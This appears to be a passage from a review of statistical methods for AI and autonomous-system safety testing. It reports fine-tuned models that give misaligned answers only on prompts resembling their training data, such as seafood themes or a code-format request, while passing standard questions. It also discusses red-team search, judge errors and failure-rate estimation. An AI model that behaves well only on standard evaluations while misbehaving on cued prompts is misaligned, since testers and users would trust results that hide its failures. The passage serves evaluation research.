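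A configuration can also look safe because the test questions don't trigger the failure. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on versions of three of those questions that had a fishing, seafood or maritime theme, even though none of these versions asked for a recipe.

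The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the same questions twice, the second time with an instruction to format the answer as code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds.

| Share of insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code format |
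|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Every mixture would score almost the same on the standard questions, so those scores couldn't guide a search. Any mixture a developer chose as safe could turn out to be unsafe. Further training on harmless conversations didn't reliably help either. Even after 10,000 of these examples, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code they had learned from.

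Asking more questions of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. If one prompt in 100 contains the cue and the model misbehaves on 5% of those, a test with 720 answers has a 30% chance of including at least one bad answer. A tester who knows the training data can instead take topics, formats and phrases from it and add them to the ordinary questions. This makes each evaluation longer but requires no extra training runs.

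The results of a search also depend on the type of test used to score each configuration. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it refused 98.1% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. Its accuracy on a test of deception was 26.9%, compared with 50.0%. A search that scored only compliance with harmful requests, as TamperBench does, would have rated this model as almost unchanged.

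Testers who receive only the finished weights have a harder task because they don't know what data the model was trained on. They have to search for the cue and the failure together, and a clean result on standard questions gives them little evidence of how the model behaves on prompts that resemble its training data.

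## What a found failure and a failed search show

One confirmed collision between a simulated car and a pedestrian proves that the braking software can fail, however the search found it and even if a thousand other drives are safe. One collision doesn't show how often the software fails. The failure has to be confirmed because some recorded failures come from chance variation in the scores or from a mistaken judge.

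### Why the highest score is misleading

Suppose a search tests 50 prompts that all have the same true score, 0.30. The tested model's answers vary, so each measured score differs from 0.30 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest measured score will be about 0.52 on average. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure, there is a 68% chance that at least one prompt will measure as a failure.

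| Prompts tested | Average highest score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |

A longer search therefore reports a higher top score even if it has found nothing worse.

In practice, some prompts really are more harmful than others. If the true scores also vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of 50 measured scores will be about 0.62, but that prompt's true score will average only about 0.46, so half of its lead over the mean is luck. The prompt is still worth investigating, but the tester shouldn't report 0.62 as its score.

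The remedy is to rerun the best candidates and average only the new scores. In the first example, four reruns of the top prompt would average about 0.30, with a standard error of 0.05. Including the original score would raise the expected average to nearly 0.35.

Reruns are useful even when a system seems to have no randomness. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models' results varied between runs even with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choices. Results from driving simulators can vary too. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving tests, warns that inconsistent results don't necessarily reveal a fault in the driving software, because the test code alone might cause them.

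If the tested system behaves randomly, a passing rerun doesn't disprove the original failure. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 20% of the time will pass five reruns in a row about a third of the time. The original failure still happened, provided the judge was right to call the answer harmful.

### When the judge is wrong

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) judged models' answers with a simple program that looked for phrases of refusal. A manual check of 50 answers put the program's error rate at about 12%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. Most of the errors were answers wrongly counted as refusals, and the check found no refusals counted as compliance. This is only weak evidence that the reported failures are real, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 50 answers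 the program had counted as compliance. If there were ten, finding no refusals among them would still be consistent with up to 26% of all such answers being refusals.

When real failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most flagged answers false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a judge flags nine of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. Of the about 29 answers flagged, only nine, or 31%, are real failures. A search that maximises the judge's score can lower that share further by collecting prompts whose answers the judge tends to wrongly flag.

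*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how the judge's mistakes affect the success rates of published kinds of attack. Evaluations usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. When the researchers adjusted for the probability that a flagged answer was really harmful, the success rates of several attacks dropped significantly. For best-of-N attacks, which try many variations of a prompt, a single flagged answer gave very little confidence that the model had failed. The paper concludes that reported improvements in attacks and defences may often reflect the judge's mistakes.

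It recommends collecting several flagged answers before counting a success. With a 2% false-alarm rate, 100 harmless answers have an 87% chance of producing at least one flag, but only a 5% chance of producing at least five. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge consistently misreads one style of answer, the tester could collect five false flags as easily as one, and only a person or a different judge would catch the mistake.

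Reference answers can cause the same problem. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Llama-2 70B classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For 45 of 10,000 sentences, the model gave the reference label a probability below 1%. These were its worst apparent mistakes, and a manual check found that 75% of the labels were wrong. Of the 136 labels it gave a probability below 5%, 67% were wrong. As a search gets closer to a model's worst apparent failures, a larger share of them may be errors in the reference answers.

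### No failures in random tests

If every random test passes, the tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $n$ passes in a row, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Random tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

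A system with a failure rate of 1% would pass 300 random tests in a row only about 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% after 300 passes also depends on what the tester believed before the tests, so the passes alone do not establish that it is 95%.

The bound applies only to the conditions the tests were drawn from. If a tester draws car speeds evenly from 1 to 22 m/s but real drivers mostly approach crossings at 14 m/s, the bound applies to the even mix of speeds, not to real driving. It also covers only failures that the judge would recognise. If the judge misses half of all failures, 300 passes bound the true failure rate at about 2%.

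### No failures in a search

The formula doesn't work for 300 tests chosen by a search. Suppose a braking system fails in 5% of drives, always when the pedestrian comes from the right. A search that starts from a near miss with a pedestrian from the left, then tests variations of it, could easily run 300 drives without a failure. The formula would put the failure rate below 1%, when it is actually 5%. The tests weren't independent draws from the conditions of use, so the passes are weak evidence about the drives the search left out.

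*Part-X* (2021) notes that ordinary falsification methods don't guarantee that failures are absent when the budget runs out, which keeps certifiers from relying on them. Its own search algorithm is designed to address this by estimating and bounding the probability that failing inputs exist, and by identifying the regions where they may lie. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on standard test functions and a model of an F-16.

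For other searches, how much an empty result shows depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. If a tester thinks there is an even chance that the system has a particular kind of failure, and the search finds nothing, the tester should lower that estimate more if the search was likely to find such a failure than if it was unlikely to.

| Chance that the search finds such a failure if it exists | Remaining chance that it exists |
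|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A tester can estimate the first column by running the search on a copy of the system with planted faults, or on an earlier version with known failures. If the search finds such failures in nine runs out of ten, an empty result on the current version is good evidence that it has no similar ones. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and the estimate doesn't cover kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

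Repeated runs also give an upper bound on the chance that another run would find a failure, because independent runs with the same settings are random draws even though the tests within each run aren't. If ten runs find nothing, the 95% upper bound is 26%. This measures how well the system withstands that particular search, not how often it fails in use.

Mitra's search used populations of 30 over 30 generations, or about 900 tests per model. It reached scores of 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but never got above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This supports only the conclusion that the same search with the same budget had more success against the first two models. Mitra doesn't claim that larger searches would also fail on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suggests that the 0.4 ceiling may depend on the budget.

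The empty result also calls for caution because the answers all scored about the same, which gave the search no direction. Every prompt was built around one generic request with no specific harmful content, so the experiment didn't test how the model responds to particular dangerous requests. The judge also tended to miss compliance, which further weakens the result. Similar doubts apply to GPT-5-Mini, on which no search in *Manifold of Failure* scored above 0.50.

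### Weighting the tests a search chose

Importance sampling can still estimate a failure rate from chosen tests if the tester knows how likely each one was to be chosen. It weights each test by $p/q$, where $p$ is the test's probability in real use and $q$ is its probability of being chosen. For example, if night drives make up 10% of real encounters but the tester makes them half of a set of 200 because they seem more dangerous, each night drive gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and each other drive gets $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$.

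| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters, $p$ | 10% | 90% |
| Share of tests, $q$ | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, $p/q$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Tests | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 12 | 1 |
| Weighted failures | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The raw failure rate is 13 out of 200, or 6.5%. The weighted estimate is 4.2 out of 200, or 2.1%.

The single daytime failure contributes almost half of this estimate. Without it, the estimate would be 1.2%, and with a second daytime failure it would be 3.0%. The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, barely lower than the 1.0 points for 200 tests drawn at random from real conditions. Testing more night drives raised the number of failures found from an expected four to 13, but hardly improved the estimate of the failure rate.

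The weights also can't correct for conditions that the search never tests. Delecki and colleagues state formally that the estimate is unbiased if $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur in use. One method in their experiments came close to breaking this requirement. On the pendulum that can fall to either side, it learned to sample falls to only one side, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The estimates varied by only about five percentage points over ten trials, so a tester who repeated the method would have had no reason to doubt the consistent results.

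The paper's method adjusts the disturbances at each moment to the state of the system, and it reproduced both kinds of fall. Across the pendulum, a pedestrian crossing and two aircraft systems, its average error in estimating the failure rate was 6% to 18% of the true rate, compared with 28% to 81% for random sampling. The true rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each trial used 50,000 simulations, which would take 42 days at 1.2 minutes each, so the method is practical only with a fast simulator or many machines.

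### Active testing of language models

*Active testing* applies weighting to benchmarks. Berrada and colleagues start with a pool of $N$ questions and can afford reference answers for only $M$ of them. A second language model, the surrogate, predicts which questions the tested model will get badly wrong, and the program is more likely to pick those. A plain average of the results would make the tested model look too bad, so the researchers use an existing formula called LURE:

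$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m=1-\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1-\frac{1}{r_m}\right).$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the tested model's loss (the size of its error) on the $m$-th question chosen, and $r_m$ is the probability with which the program picked that question, divided by the average probability for the questions still in the pool. If every remaining question has the same chance of being picked, all weights equal 1. With $N=1{,}000$ and $M=100$, a first question that had four times the average chance gets a weight of 0.32, and one that had half the average chance gets 1.90.

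On four text-classification tasks, the median error was 32% lower than with random sampling. Because the researchers measured squared error, random sampling would need roughly 1.5 times as many labelled questions to be as accurate. They describe reductions of 25% to 50% as typical and 80% as the best case. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. The film-review sentences caused the one clear failure, because the program preferred questions where the error looked large, and many of those had wrong labels. Removing these sentences from the pool solved the problem.

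A tester normally runs active testing only once, so the researchers also provide a way to estimate its error from a single run. They resample the weighted losses and measure how much the average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% in most runs after the first 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee because the losses aren't independent.

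Choosing questions badly can be worse than choosing them at random. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to multiple-choice questions by turning each into a statement that a model judges true or false. The best of its nine selection rules lowered the error by about 40% on average over three sets of medical and science questions. Selecting by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error, apparently because the model is often confident when it is wrong. Only two of the nine rules beat random sampling on average. The 40% may overstate what the best rule would achieve on new questions, because the best of nine results on the same data is likely to be inflated.

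Wu and colleagues focus on the confidence interval. Their method learns from earlier models' answers and gives each question $j$ a predicted probability $\hat p_j$ that the new model will answer it correctly. Each time the program picks a question $i$ with probability $q(i)$ and sees the result $z_i$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), it makes an estimate of the model's accuracy:

$$\phi=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_i-\hat p_i}{N\,q(i)}.$$

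The final estimate is the average of these values. For example, suppose the predictions for 1,000 questions average 0.80, and the program picks a question with a predicted probability of 0.70 and twice the average chance of selection. A wrong answer gives a value of 0.80 + (0 − 0.70)/2 = 0.45, and a right answer gives 0.80 + (1 − 0.70)/2 = 0.95. The second term corrects for prediction errors on average, so poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

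The method needed up to five times fewer questions than random sampling for an interval of the same width. The program must be able to pick the same question more than once, and the 95% guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. A simple formula holds exactly for any sample size, but with 1,200 questions it gave an interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points, which is useless for a quantity between 0% and 100%.

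### Letting a surrogate fill the gaps

*Bayesian quadrature* relies on predictions without such a correction. In ProEval, Huang and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the tested questions and average its predictions over all $N$ questions. If $S$ is the overall failure rate, its estimated mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac1N\sum_{j}\mu_t(x_j), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[S]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,j'}k_t(x_j,x_{j'}).$$

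Here $k_t$ is the covariance that remains between two questions after $t$ tests. The program picks the next question to reduce the variance of $S$ as much as possible. This choice doesn't depend on the scores, so a tester can select a whole batch in advance.

In the earlier example with three questions, a failure on question 1 leads the surrogate to predict that the new model will also fail question 2 and pass question 3. After this single test, the estimated failure rate is two thirds with zero variance, which means no reported uncertainty. If the new model actually passes questions 2 and 3, its true failure rate is one third, half the estimate.

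For Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of ProEval's improvement came from earlier models' results. With 1% of each benchmark, random sampling had an average error of 6.7 percentage points over the nine benchmarks. Bayesian quadrature with randomly chosen questions reduced this to 2.7, and choosing them deliberately reduced it to 1.5. The reported saving of 8 to 65 times therefore depends on having results from similar models, and badly matched ones could raise the error up to a hundredfold. ProEval also proves a limit on the error, but the limit is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. The experiments used at most 15 earlier models, far fewer than any benchmark had questions.

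*Bayesian Safety Validation*, the method that Moss and colleagues developed for aircraft systems, uses a surrogate both to find failures and to estimate their rate. The system returns only pass or fail, and a Gaussian process turns the results into a predicted failure probability $\hat f(x)$ with uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$. In each round, the search runs three tests:

1. Exploration picks an input with high uncertainty, to look for new failure regions.
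2. Boundary refinement picks an input where $\hat f(1-\hat f)+0.1\,\hat\sigma$ is high, which is usually where failure and success are about equally likely.
3. Failure sampling draws an input from the predicted failure region, favouring inputs that are common in use.

The first two rules also favour common conditions at first, but this preference fades over time so that the search can cover unlikely ones. At the end, the program applies the surrogate to a fine grid of inputs and adds up how common the predicted failures are:

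$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat f(x_i)\ge0.5\}}{\sum_i p(x_i)}.$$

To see what each rule contributes, the researchers ran 90 tests on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and averaged the results over five runs.

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
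| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Exploration alone estimated the rate almost as well as the full method but found few failures. Boundary refinement alone tended to stay at the first failure region it found, so it was of little use for estimating the rate.

The researchers then tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images during landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 simulated tests, 571 were failures, and the estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%. The same number of random tests would have produced about six failures and an estimate typically off by around 40% of the rate. Cutting that error to 10% would take about 17,000 random tests.

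The runway detector's true failure rate is unknown, so the experiment can't show how accurate the estimate is. On three artificial problems with known rates, the method came close to the true rate within 1,000 tests, and on two of them after about 100. Random sampling needed several orders of magnitude more tests. The estimate depends heavily on $p(x)$, which for the runway detector was assumed rather than fitted to flight records. The grid has 500 values per input, so two inputs need 250,000 points and five would need about 31 trillion. If the surrogate predicts no failures in a region that has them, the estimate omits those failures.

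### Failure modes that no test has shown

A low failure rate doesn't tell a tester whether new kinds of failure remain. The *Good–Turing estimate* addresses this with a simple count. If $f_1$ failure modes appeared exactly once in $n$ random tests, the chance that the next random test shows a new mode is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 200 random tests reveal ten failure modes, of which two are common, two appeared twice and six appeared once. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new mode is $6/200$, or 3%. Six of the 200 tests revealed a mode that none of the other 199 did, so a test removed at random has a $6/200$ chance of being one of them. The next test is in much the same position as the removed one.

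The estimate gives the combined probability of the unseen modes but not their number. A 3% chance could come from one mode that occurs in 3% of tests or from 30 modes that each occur in 0.1%. The Chao1 formula estimates a minimum total by adding $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of modes already seen, where $f_2$ is the number that appeared twice. Here it gives 10 + 9, or 19 modes. If one of the two modes that appeared twice had appeared a third time, the estimate would rise to 28.

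Both estimates depend on how the tester groups failures. If a clustering program splits one mode into several, more modes have a single example and the estimates go up. A judge's isolated mistakes have the same effect. If three of the six single examples were false alarms, the chance of a new mode would be 1.5%.

The reasoning behind the estimate doesn't hold for an adaptive search, because its next test isn't like the earlier ones. Suppose a search finds the same six rare modes and then tests ten variations of each. Every mode found now has more than one example, so the estimate drops to zero even though the extra tests gave no information about other modes. A search that rewards novelty would instead raise the estimate by collecting many modes with only one example each.

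In software fuzzing, *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for species, where a species might be a path through the program, and uses the Good–Turing estimate for the risk that remains when testing stops. It also examines the bias that arises when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets this estimate narrowly, as the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. The paper leaves it to future work to develop methods for cases where the statistical assumptions fail.

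*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing such estimators on artificial programs with known answers and checking whether the estimates change when a different unit counts as one sample.

A tester can choose that unit to avoid the adaptive bias, either by setting aside part of the budget for random tests and basing the estimate only on those, or by counting whole runs instead of single tests. If ten independent runs of the same search reveal five modes that each appeared in only one run, an eleventh run should find about $5/10 = 0.5$ new modes on average. This estimate helps the tester decide whether more runs of that search are worthwhile. It doesn't account for failure modes that the search can't reach, which a different search might find in its first run.
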